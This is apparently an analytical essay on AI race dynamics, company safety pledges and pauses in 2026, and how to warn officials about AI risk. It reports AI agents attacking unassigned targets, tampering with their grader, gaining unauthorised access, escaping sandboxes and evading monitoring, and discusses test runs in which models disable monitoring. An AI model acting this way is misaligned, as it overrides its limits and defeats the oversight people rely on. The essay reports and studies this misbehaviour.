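Marks's second reason, the race, can keep a company building even if everyone in it sees the danger clearly. Northgate and Calder are two invented AI companies, each deciding whether to build a very powerful system. Building is worth 10 to the company that does it. A disaster costs each company 100, whoever causes it. Northgate's directors think that a small risk remains even if both companies hold back, and that Calder is much the more careless of the two. They estimate:

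| Who builds | Chance of disaster | Northgate's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 20% | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Only Calder | 19% | 0 − 19 = −19 |
| Only Northgate | 6% | 10 − 6 = +4 |
| Neither | 5% | 0 − 5 = −5 |

Northgate doesn't know whether Calder will build, but it does better by building in either case. If Calder builds, Northgate ends up with −10 by building and −19 by holding back. If Calder holds back, Northgate gets +4 by building and −5 by holding back. Calder's directors use the same figures with the names exchanged, so both companies build and each ends up with −10. If neither had built, each would have ended up with −5, which both would have preferred. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

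Every director in the example believes there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster. None of them has refused to read a report or explained one away, and another study confirming the figure would change nothing.

However, the two boards can't both be right, because each thinks a disaster is much more likely if its rival builds alone than if it does so itself. At least one of them has misjudged the danger of its own system. The trap doesn't depend on that mistake, though. Suppose both boards agree that the chance of disaster is 12.5 per cent if either company builds alone. If its rival builds, a company gets −10 by building and −12.5 by holding back. If its rival holds back, it gets −2.5 by building and −5 by holding back. Each company still does better by building, though both would prefer that neither did. Competition is therefore enough to keep two companies building even when they share accurate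 beliefs.

In both versions, a company builds because building adds less than 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster. With a loss of 100, it would take 10 points of extra risk to cancel the gain. The total risk can be very high without affecting the decision. If the rival's system alone made disaster 80 per cent likely and a second system raised that to 81, a purely self-interested board would still build.

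These figures leave out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. If the public would lose 900 on top of Northgate's 100, adding 7.5 percentage points of risk creates an expected loss of 75, of which 67.5 falls on the public, while Northgate gains 10. A board that ignores the public's loss is selfish, but it isn't necessarily deceiving itself.

AI executives say they care about the public, which makes the race a weaker excuse for building. If a catastrophe would cause a total loss of 1,000, each percentage point of added risk raises the expected loss by 10, and human extinction would be a far greater loss than 1,000. Executives who count everyone's losses can justify building by arguing either that the benefits to the public outweigh the added risk or that their company's participation lowers the risk.

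### Amodei's case that Anthropic lowers the risk

Dario Amodei makes both arguments. In his November 2026 essay, he explains how a careful company could lower the total danger through what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, which helps it recruit, and Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of the practice. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in adopting it.

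He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. So Anthropic's participation lowers the risk in one way and raises it in another, and nobody has measured either effect. In the example's terms, suppose that Anthropic's good practices remove 4 points from the danger posed by its rivals, while its own systems and the faster race add 6. Its participation then raises the risk by 2 points, but it would lower the risk by 2 if the practices removed 8.

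Some evidence supports the first part. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI then made a similar commitment, and the accord that AI companies signed at the White House later that month encouraged others to follow. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises the commitment but says neither company has delivered all the access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence. If he is right, getting rivals to match those standards doesn't help much, and racing to stay ahead is harmful.

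Amodei can also point to sacrifices. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. This is his own account, but decisions like that would make a careful company's participation worthwhile.

### Where avoidance can re-enter

A company's board can accept the warning in full and still deceive itself about how much its own company adds to the danger. Suppose there are two developers, Calder and Northgate, and the true chance of disaster is 8 per cent if only Calder builds and 20 per cent if both do. Suppose also that Northgate counts disaster as a loss of 100 and building as a gain of 10. If Calder builds, Northgate's expected loss is 8 if it holds back and 10 if it builds, so it should hold back. But if its directors wrongly believe that Calder alone makes the chance of disaster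 19 per cent, they will build, because they expect to lose 19 by holding back. They are right about the total risk, but they think Northgate adds 1 percentage point to it when it adds 12.

A researcher who asked these directors only how likely a disaster was would find nothing wrong with their answers. But the directors overestimate how reckless their rival is or how safe their own methods are, and either belief is convenient for someone who wants to continue.

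Developers' beliefs about their rivals also rest on poor evidence. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Kunda argues that wishes influence belief most when evidence is thin, so a company that cannot see a competitor's safety work can more easily imagine that the competitor is careless. The missing-evidence account may therefore apply to these developers after all, although the evidence they lack is about one another rather than about AI. Independent evaluators who worked inside several companies could supply some of that evidence.

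The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways in which people keep a clear conscience while doing something they would otherwise condemn. They may compare their conduct with someone else's worse conduct, or spread the responsibility over so many people that nobody feels it. Marks's explanation that rivals are less responsible and that no single company can end the race would let developers do both. The explanation could also be true, since a rival may be careless even if an engineer thinks about that carelessness mainly when he needs an excuse.

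Researchers could anonymously survey staff at several companies about how much each company adds to the danger. If most people named their own employer as the safest, many would have to be wrong. But they may favor their employer because they chose one they already considered safe, or because they know more about its precautions. Asking people the same questions before they accept a job offer and again a year later would separate the choice of employer from the effects of working there, although new employees also learn things that applicants don't know.

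Opinion surveys are a more limited check. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, so Hubinger's estimate isn't unique to people who work for AI companies. Alexander also points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, so they probably didn't invent the danger to sell their products.

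Neither point supports the belief that one's own company makes the world safer. An academic's estimate of the danger can't confirm that a particular company reduces it. Founders have had a strong motive to believe that theirs does since they started their companies, and this is the belief that allows them to keep building.

Staff may also come to think that losing control would not be so bad. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, recounts a report that some Anthropic employees had agreed that humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Others strongly dispute this view, and Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. If the report is accurate, the employees may have reasoned their way to that view, or colleagues whose careers depend on the same project may have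 made it easier for one another to hold a comforting belief, as in Bénabou's model of group denial. An outsider cannot tell which from a news report.

### Asking for rules that bind everyone

Northgate and Calder would both gain from an enforceable agreement not to build, since each would go from −10 to −5. Companies that really are trapped in a race should therefore ask for rules that bind everyone, including themselves. A company that merely uses the race as an excuse would have no reason to want it to end.

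Both leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have asked for something like this since June 2026. Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But it warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments must decide the rules, not private companies acting alone.

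In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to deliberately slow AI development. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it, and the company endorsed it. OpenAI's head of safety also signed, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Critics asked why an industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself, as The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) recounts. The two-company example gives one answer. Northgate can stop itself, but it can't stop Calder, and if it stops alone it goes from −10 to −19. The objection would be much stronger if the companies could agree among themselves to stop, but competitors who jointly restrict their output may be breaking antitrust law. UA.News reports that OpenAI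 has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) developed the request into a plan that September. Companies would first admit independent evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify them.

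Amodei said he wanted this now because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to tamper with the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every developer to act as though the incident had been its own.

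Amodei had believed in the danger for years, but the break-in changed his view of how soon it might arrive. He had thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the extra time. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from a year or two of delay. This is the clearest case of a developer changing position in response to evidence. The timing also suits Anthropic, since a pause became worthwhile only after the company had caught up with its rivals, and an outsider can't tell how much that influenced him.

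Companies risk little by asking for regulation they are unlikely to get. How they act once lawmakers start drafting bills is better evidence of what they want, and that record is mixed. According to UA.News, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public in October, and one of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise it, particularly its treatment of state laws. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Either Anthropic listened to its critics or it gave up a position it could no longer hold in public.

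The blogger thezvi asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every developer in the world joined it. If he would, the race explains why he builds; if not, he is relying on the benefits of AI and on his belief that Anthropic can build it safely. Amodei has called a pause "undesirable" as well as infeasible, which suggests that competition is only part of the explanation. Thezvi's main complaint is that Amodei states his belief about safety without defending it, although Anthropic's head of alignment research says the company has no plan for superintelligence.

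### A dropped pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

The two-company example predicts this. When the time comes to honor such a pledge, building is still the better choice whatever the rival does, so a self-interested company will want to escape it. A company with a long lead, however, can stop for a while without being overtaken. Anthropic's new condition closely follows this logic, and nobody there had to deny the danger to write it.

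A motivated avoider would also change a standard it had set in advance. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise, so their existence alone can't explain the change. The company may have underestimated how close the race would become, or it may have found the promise easy to make while the danger was far away. Internal records from both dates could show which. If the directors came to see their rivals as more reckless as the pledge came closer to applying, without new information about those rivals, that would be evidence of motivated avoidance.

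Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Northgate would have reason to stop if it discovered that its own system added more than 10 points to the risk, but not if it discovered something that raised the danger from Calder's system equally whether or not Northgate stopped. Anthropic's promise is hard to rely on without knowing which kind of discovery would trigger it, or who would decide that it had been made.

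### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some training in August, after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI says it started that run on 28 August. Sam Altman said capabilities had begun to advance faster than the company's ability to keep them safe, and called for common industry standards.

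In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. According to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*, the company later froze and rebuilt parts of its model training system because its checks couldn't keep up with the number of new training environments.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its defenses. The agents found ways out that its engineers hadn't known about, and the engineers closed them before training restarted.

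The missing-evidence account explains this sequence well. OpenAI learned something new from the incident, stopped to find out more, and restarted once it had repaired what it found. On this account, the length of the pause should depend on the test results, and OpenAI should restart only when somebody has good evidence that the repairs work. OpenAI says the repairs worked. But on 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

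A company engaged in avoidance might also have paused for 11 days. It would have treated the incident as a network fault, repaired it, and never asked what the model's behavior implied about the next model. A company under competitive pressure might have asked that question, concluded that a long pause would be wise, and taken a short one because a rival was close behind. OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". A company that judged the risk from current models to be low, as Hubinger does at Anthropic, could have thought 11 days was enough.

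Short pauses after public incidents are poor evidence of what a company believes. Suppose a frightened company would pause in 95 per cent of cases, and an unworried one in 75 per cent because its lawyers and customers would demand it. A frightened company would then be only about 1.3 times as likely to pause as an unworried one. A delay that doesn't follow an incident is stronger evidence. If a frightened company would announce one in 20 per cent of cases and an unworried one in 4 per cent, the frightened company would be five times as likely to do so.

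Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model was of this second kind. The company postponed the first and most expensive stage of training from November until at least January to improve its security and alignment. In a statement quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is also hard to explain by the February policy, which released Anthropic from having to pause when it had no significant lead.

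Anthropic sacrificed little progress. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company continued its smaller-scale research, which will recover some of the lost time. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a company that lost six weeks of a year completely would still make as much progress that year as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the previous year's pace.

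Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, because a stockbroker recommended the shares and an important stock index added them on the same day. But Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues that slowing down benefits AI companies financially, since each new model costs far more than the last. If this means an unworried company would announce such a delay in 10 per cent of cases instead of 4, the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 2.

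Anthropic made other changes that are harder to explain as good business. It moved dozens of engineers off improving its models' abilities and onto safety and security work, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. It also delayed full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new models, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

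In the same announcement, Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen later. The gap is a rough measure of how much competition holds Anthropic back. A company that believed in the longer wait but feared losing ground to rivals would act roughly as Anthropic has, adopting a short wait alone and asking lawmakers to impose a longer one on everybody. But so would a company that wanted credit for a precaution it hoped never to take. If Congress passed a 60-day rule, the first company would welcome it, while the second would look for exceptions.

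Amodei has promised to extend the training delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. Anthropic would lose more ground to its competitors with each further week, so an extension would be stronger evidence of what its leaders believe than the first six weeks were. A restart on schedule would be harder to interpret unless Anthropic published the standard it had set for itself in November and let METR check whether the company had met it.

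## How to warn under each explanation

A scientist who gets an hour with Helen Marsh should spend it explaining the evidence if she lacks it. If she avoids the subject because she expects blame or thinks nothing can help, more evidence may only give her more to avoid. The scientist usually won't know which is true. Research is of limited help because nearly all participants in experiments on warnings were ordinary members of the public. Most knew little about AI, and hardly any could pass a law or postpone a model.

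### When evidence is missing

Someone who lacks evidence needs to hear it from a person who can answer questions. Briefings given to British parliamentarians suggest that a meeting can reach officials who would never read a technical paper.

It makes sense to begin with what the listener already believes. Noah Wilson, who campaigns for public outreach on AI risk, kept hearing two objections from friends and family. One was that people always fear new technology and the disaster never comes. The other was that a machine has no desires and so no reason to turn on anyone. Citing a list of worried experts answers neither objection. Wilson answered the second by explaining instrumental convergence. He thinks this often worked, though his listeners knew him and may have agreed out of politeness.

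When an official knows the arguments but rejects them, the scientist needs to ask her which step she doubts and bring evidence about it.

Demonstrations help people who find the argument abstract, but only if they know how the researchers chose what to show. Suppose a dangerous model disables its monitoring in 5 per cent of test runs, and a harmless one does so by accident in 0.5 per cent. If researchers run a model once in front of Marsh and it disables its monitoring, the likelihood ratio is 10. If they run it 1,000 times beforehand and play her a recording of the worst run, the recording is almost no evidence of danger, because they would get one from a harmless model 99 per cent of the time. She would learn far more from the number of runs in which the model disabled its monitoring, about 50 for a dangerous model and about 5 for a harmless one.

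There is some evidence that admitting doubt strengthens a warning, though people who give warnings may worry that it does the opposite. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites an experiment in which people credited scientists with more expertise when they presented arguments on both sides. The scientist could tell Marsh that expert estimates of the danger differ enormously, and name a test result that would lower her own estimate. That would give Marsh something to check, which is useful even if she leaves the meeting unconvinced.

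### What a few minutes of reading can do

Wilson also tested short explanations on 100 Americans. He recruited 80 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and the other 20 were friends and family. Each person spent about three minutes reading one of four texts, then reported how much it had changed their views. Seventy-nine per cent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, including 21 per cent who were much more concerned. About 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. A story about gradually losing control of AI had the highest average effect, and an explanation of how AI takes its goals literally had the lowest. With about 25 readers for each text, these differences could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.18 for concern).

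Wilson's pilot can't establish his conclusion that it is very feasible to change public opinion about AI risk. It had no comparison group, he didn't ask what people thought before they read, and anyone who has just read a text about catastrophe can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Field asked AI experts for their opinions before and after reading and found no clear change. Experts may be harder to persuade than the public, but the difference in method alone could explain the contrast.

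Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a much stronger test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They conducted three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so they would all sound alike.

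The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 and no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. So a brief warning shifts opinion a little, at least for the length of a survey. An official who has already seen many such headlines may not respond at all.

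### Fear and workable action

Psychologists have worried since the 1950s that a frightening message makes people stop listening. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes three defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953. People may stop paying attention, turn on the speaker, or avoid the message by forgetting it or playing down the threat. According to a later theory, the extended parallel process model, people react this way when the threat seems great but they doubt that the recommended action would work or that they could take it. They then try to control their fear instead of the danger, as *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains. Tomas Lind behaves much as this theory predicts when he declines the test of his company's model.

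Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 samples and about 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which would put the average recipient ahead of about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message included an efficacy statement, which assures people that the recommended action works or that they can take it. They found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired, even without such a statement. The results for messages that used the word "death" did not match the predictions of terror management theory.

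Results from individual experiments varied widely around that average. In one of the larger experiments, by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low and an effect of 0.81 when efficacy was high. But Wurtele and Maddux, with 40 people for each comparison, found the largest effect for a message without any efficacy statement.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these studies. University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts the 2015 result with a 2013 analysis of six studies, in which threat had an effect only when efficacy was high. Dolores Albarracín, a member of the 2015 team, noted that many of the experiments compared more frightening messages with less frightening ones, rather than frightened people with calm ones. She also advised against relying on fear alone, according to Medical Xpress'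 *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). Evidence about behavior is thin in some fields. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, only one of which measured behavior. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

A patient can get vaccinated without anyone else's agreement, whereas Marsh needs a minister, a parliament and perhaps other countries to act with her. Climate campaigns are a closer comparison in this respect. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective message described successful campaigns and told readers that taking part would make them happier.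 It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points, but the effects of its two parts can't be separated. One measure of advocacy was whether people wrote a letter to their representative, which the researchers then delivered.

When an official doubts that anything can be done, the scientist should propose a specific action and give a reason to think it would work. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear was more effective at getting people to do something once than at getting them to do it repeatedly, so asking the official to introduce a reporting bill may work better than asking them to take AI risk seriously from now on.

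The reassurance also has to be true. Evan Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so an honest scientist can't tell Marsh that engineers know how to make it safe. The scientist can instead say that a government could require companies to report incidents, or give a regulator the power to stop a training run.

### When people dislike the solution

Naming an action can make a warning less convincing if the listener objects to that action. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies of whether people doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. In one, described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed policy. Among the Republicans, 22 per cent believed that temperatures would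 rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, compared with 55 per cent when it relied on the free market. The policy made no difference to the Democrats' beliefs. But in another study, on violent break-ins, people who favored gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happened if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants from both parties, so the two Republican figures probably represent a few dozen people each. There is also an innocent explanation, which is that a Republican who sees a climate forecast attached to a carbon tax may infer that an activist produced the forecast and therefore trust it less. In that case, changing the messenger would help as much as changing the policy.

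Under either explanation, the scientist should settle what the evidence shows before she discusses remedies, and then offer more than one. A lawmaker who opposes new regulators might accept compulsory insurance or more money for government testing. But a remedy that everybody likes is useless if it doesn't reduce the danger, so the scientist needs to say what each one would fail to prevent.

### Making bad news cheaper to hear

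Some people avoid evidence because believing it would hurt them personally. Ines Duarte would have less to lose by believing the evidence if a minister promised not to blame anyone for dropping the safety rules. The scientist can also help by starting with the good reasons Duarte had two years ago and then explaining what researchers have learned since. Duarte can then change her mind without conceding that she was foolish.

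Psychologists have tried a more general method called self-affirmation. Before reading unwelcome information, a person writes for a few minutes about something she values, such as her friendships. The theory is that people who feel secure in one part of their lives have less need to defend another. In 2015, Tracy Epton and colleagues combined experiments on health behavior and found that the exercise made people slightly more willing to accept a health message. When several teams of political scientists later tried it on Americans' political attitudes and beliefs, it had little effect. It is therefore unlikely to help much in a dispute that has become partisan, and few ministers would agree to do the writing exercise.

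Lowering the cost of bad news can matter more than adding to the evidence. Lind turned down a free test, worth −0.8 to him, because a bad result would cost him 10 and a repair had only a one-in-five chance of success. If his board promises not to punish him for a bad result and that lowers the cost to 4, the sum becomes

value of looking = 0.2 × (30 × 0.2 − 4) = +0.4

Lind now takes the test, although nobody has told him anything new about the model or the repair.

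### Making ignorance expensive

Governments can also discourage companies from staying ignorant, but a badly designed rule encourages it. Suppose a new law requires Lind to publish any flaw he knows about, and publication would add 5 to the original loss from a bad result. The test is now worth 0.2 × (6 − 15), or −1.8. The law gives Lind a stronger reason to stay ignorant, because he doesn't have to publish a flaw he never found.

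A duty to disclose therefore needs a duty to test. If refusing the test brings a fine of 3 and the regulator always discovers a refusal, testing is worth −1.8 + 3, or +1.2, compared with refusing. If the regulator discovers a refusal only half the time, the expected fine is 1.5, testing is worth −0.3, and Lind still refuses. Whistleblower protection can make discovery more likely. If letting engineers safely report that their managers turned down a test raises the chance of discovery to 80 per cent, the expected fine is 2.4 and testing is worth +0.6, so Lind tests.

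Such protection also makes it harder for a company lawyer to keep findings out of the files, since any employee at the meeting could report what the testers said. Managers might respond by inviting fewer people. A regulator can reduce that problem by requiring outside testers to send it their results directly.

The same approach can work for governments. If a country's AI testing institute had to publish a summary of each serious finding, and the ministry had to answer it in public within 60 days, Marsh could no longer leave a report unopened without explaining why. She might still write an empty answer, but she would know before reading the report that she had to defend her view of it. Tetlock's experiments suggest that people weigh evidence more carefully when they know this in advance.

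### Agreeing on the response in advance

It is easier to agree on how to respond to a test result before the test is run, because nobody yet knows whose plans the result will upset. Marsh and the scientists could sign a one-page note in January. Under its terms, an independent laboratory might run a certain model 100 times in a realistic setting. If the model disabled its monitoring in more than 5 runs, the ministry would introduce a bill on incident reporting within 30 days.

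A test with too few runs can easily give a false alarm. A model that disables its monitoring in 4 per cent of runs over the long term, which is below the 5 per cent limit, would still do so in more than 5 of 100 runs about 21 per cent of the time by chance, and a skeptic could fairly object to that result. With 1,000 runs and a limit of 50, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 5 per cent. If the two sides agree on the number of runs before the test, neither can raise a new objection to it after seeing the result.

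The note should list every measure the scientists want, because in Lilley and Wheaton's survey, answering a question in advance constrained people only on that exact question. It should also specify who decides whether the result counts.

Such an agreement can still fail. A company that knows the test can train its model to pass it, so the laboratory needs to keep the details secret or change them. The official can also break her word, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, unless a law or the prospect of public embarrassment deters her. Even a broken agreement is informative, though, because Marsh has to state in public which part of the January note she no longer accepts.

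### Choosing the messenger

If a company had agreed beforehand to let a university laboratory run its test and publish whatever it found, a reassuring result could have appeared as easily as an alarming one. Owen Pryce would then have had no reason to give the company's alarming study less than its proper weight, whereas better charts would not have made him trust it.

To persuade people like Pryce, campaigners should therefore look for speakers who gain nothing from being believed, and should disclose who paid for their work. If every available speaker has an interest, choosing several whose interests conflict helps. Pryce might discount a warning from an AI company or a trade union alone, but he would find it harder to explain why both would invent the same test result.

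Changing the speaker's manner has had mixed results. The plan for the climate scientist megastudy cites one study in which short biographies made scientists seem more trustworthy, and an experiment in which messages tailored to American conservatives did not increase their trust in scientists.

Costly signals are harder to arrange, because no campaign can count on people resigning as Jacob Coxon did. A company can also show that it means what it says by supporting a specific bill that would reduce its profits, or by giving outside evaluators the right to publish without its approval. These sacrifices are smaller than giving up a career, but they are ongoing, and observers can check whether the company backs out when they start to hurt it.

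### Warning rivals together

The boards of Northgate and Calder already believe AI is dangerous, but each keeps building because the other is building. If a scientist briefs them separately, both may keep building even if she doubles their fear of AI. She should speak to them together and propose an agreement that lets each check whether the other is complying.

How much checking is enough depends on the reward for cheating. Under the original figures, Northgate gets −5 if neither company builds, +4 if it secretly builds alone and −10 if both build. Suppose both have promised not to build, and inspectors have a probability *p* of catching Northgate in time for Calder to start building as well. Then

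expected result of cheating = (1 − *p*) × 4 − *p* × 10 = 4 − 14*p*

Northgate does better to keep its promise when the expected result of cheating is less than −5, which requires *p* to exceed 9/14, or about 64 per cent. Inspectors who caught only half of all cheating could not sustain the agreement. If a government added a fine of 16 for any company they caught, the expected result would fall to 4 − 30*p*, and any chance of detection above 30 per cent would be enough.

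A warning to companies in a race should therefore include details that a warning to the public could leave out, such as who would employ the inspectors and which computers they would monitor. It should also include evidence about each company's safety work, in case either board has misjudged the other.

Governments can be in the same position. A warning addressed only to Washington does not answer President Trump's argument about China. A joint statement by American and Chinese scientists, with a proposal that both governments could verify, would. It would not persuade an official who uses the rival as an excuse, but it would show whether she loses interest in stopping once the rival agrees to stop.

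### Speaking of nearer harms or of extinction

Many campaigners think they should say less about extinction and more about harms that people already recognize. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, covering six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest of the six themes, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

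Trippenbach and colleagues hope that action on nearer harms will also reduce the larger danger. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead a government to require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also be useful against a loss of control. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. They admit this may not happen and politicians could stop at age limits for chatbots.

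The survey is weaker evidence for this strategy than its ranking suggests. The method compares the six messages only with one another, so it doesn't measure how many people any of them would move to act. Respondents also had to predict what would make them act, which people often do badly. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, because they felt retraining was their own responsibility.

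Trippenbach and colleagues partly use terror management theory to explain why extinction messages are weak. That theory's central experiments have replicated poorly, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested their explanation on AI. They also ran their survey before Coxon's post and the alarm in Congress that followed it.

Other critics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords has described apocalyptic fears as exaggerated and warned against letting them distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. The article adds that concern with a future disaster can lead wealthy countries to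 overlook people elsewhere whom technology is already harming.

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this objection, and found no consistent evidence for it among the public. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the third, with 4,800 people, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read. Gilardi says in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

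The experiments can't settle whether discussing superintelligence draws lawmakers' attention away from deepfakes. Citizens can worry about both at once, but a committee has limited time, and an afternoon spent on superintelligence can't also be spent on deepfakes.

Another argument for speaking plainly is that officials need to know what a law is for. If the scientist fears a loss of control but talks to Marsh about jobs, Marsh may sensibly respond with a retraining scheme, which would do nothing about loss of control. She may also feel deceived when she learns the real reason for the visit. More than 100 British parliamentarians have backed a statement that mentions extinction, so the word does not always put politicians off.

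Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public, and their advice may be right for that purpose. An official who can write rules is better served by hearing the scientist's actual reason. The scientist can still mention nearer harms, as long as she believes in them too and the measure she wants would reduce both. Incident reporting is one such measure, because the same form can cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm and a model that evades its monitors.

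### Choosing a message for a mixed audience

A speaker often has to address a whole room at once. Suppose a campaigner is preparing a talk for 200 officials. Some of them lack evidence and the rest are avoiding it. She could give a talk full of evidence, which would win over 40 per cent of those who lack it but only 5 per cent of the avoiders. Or she could concentrate on what officials can do, which would win over 20 per cent of those who lack evidence and 25 per cent of the avoiders. If *s* is the share who lack evidence, the two talks do equally well when

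0.40*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*) = 0.20*s* + 0.25(1 − *s*)

This simplifies to 0.20*s* = 0.20(1 − *s*), so they break even when *s* is one half.

| Share of the audience that lacks evidence | Won over by the evidence talk | Won over by the action talk |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 29.5% | 21.5% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 23.5% |

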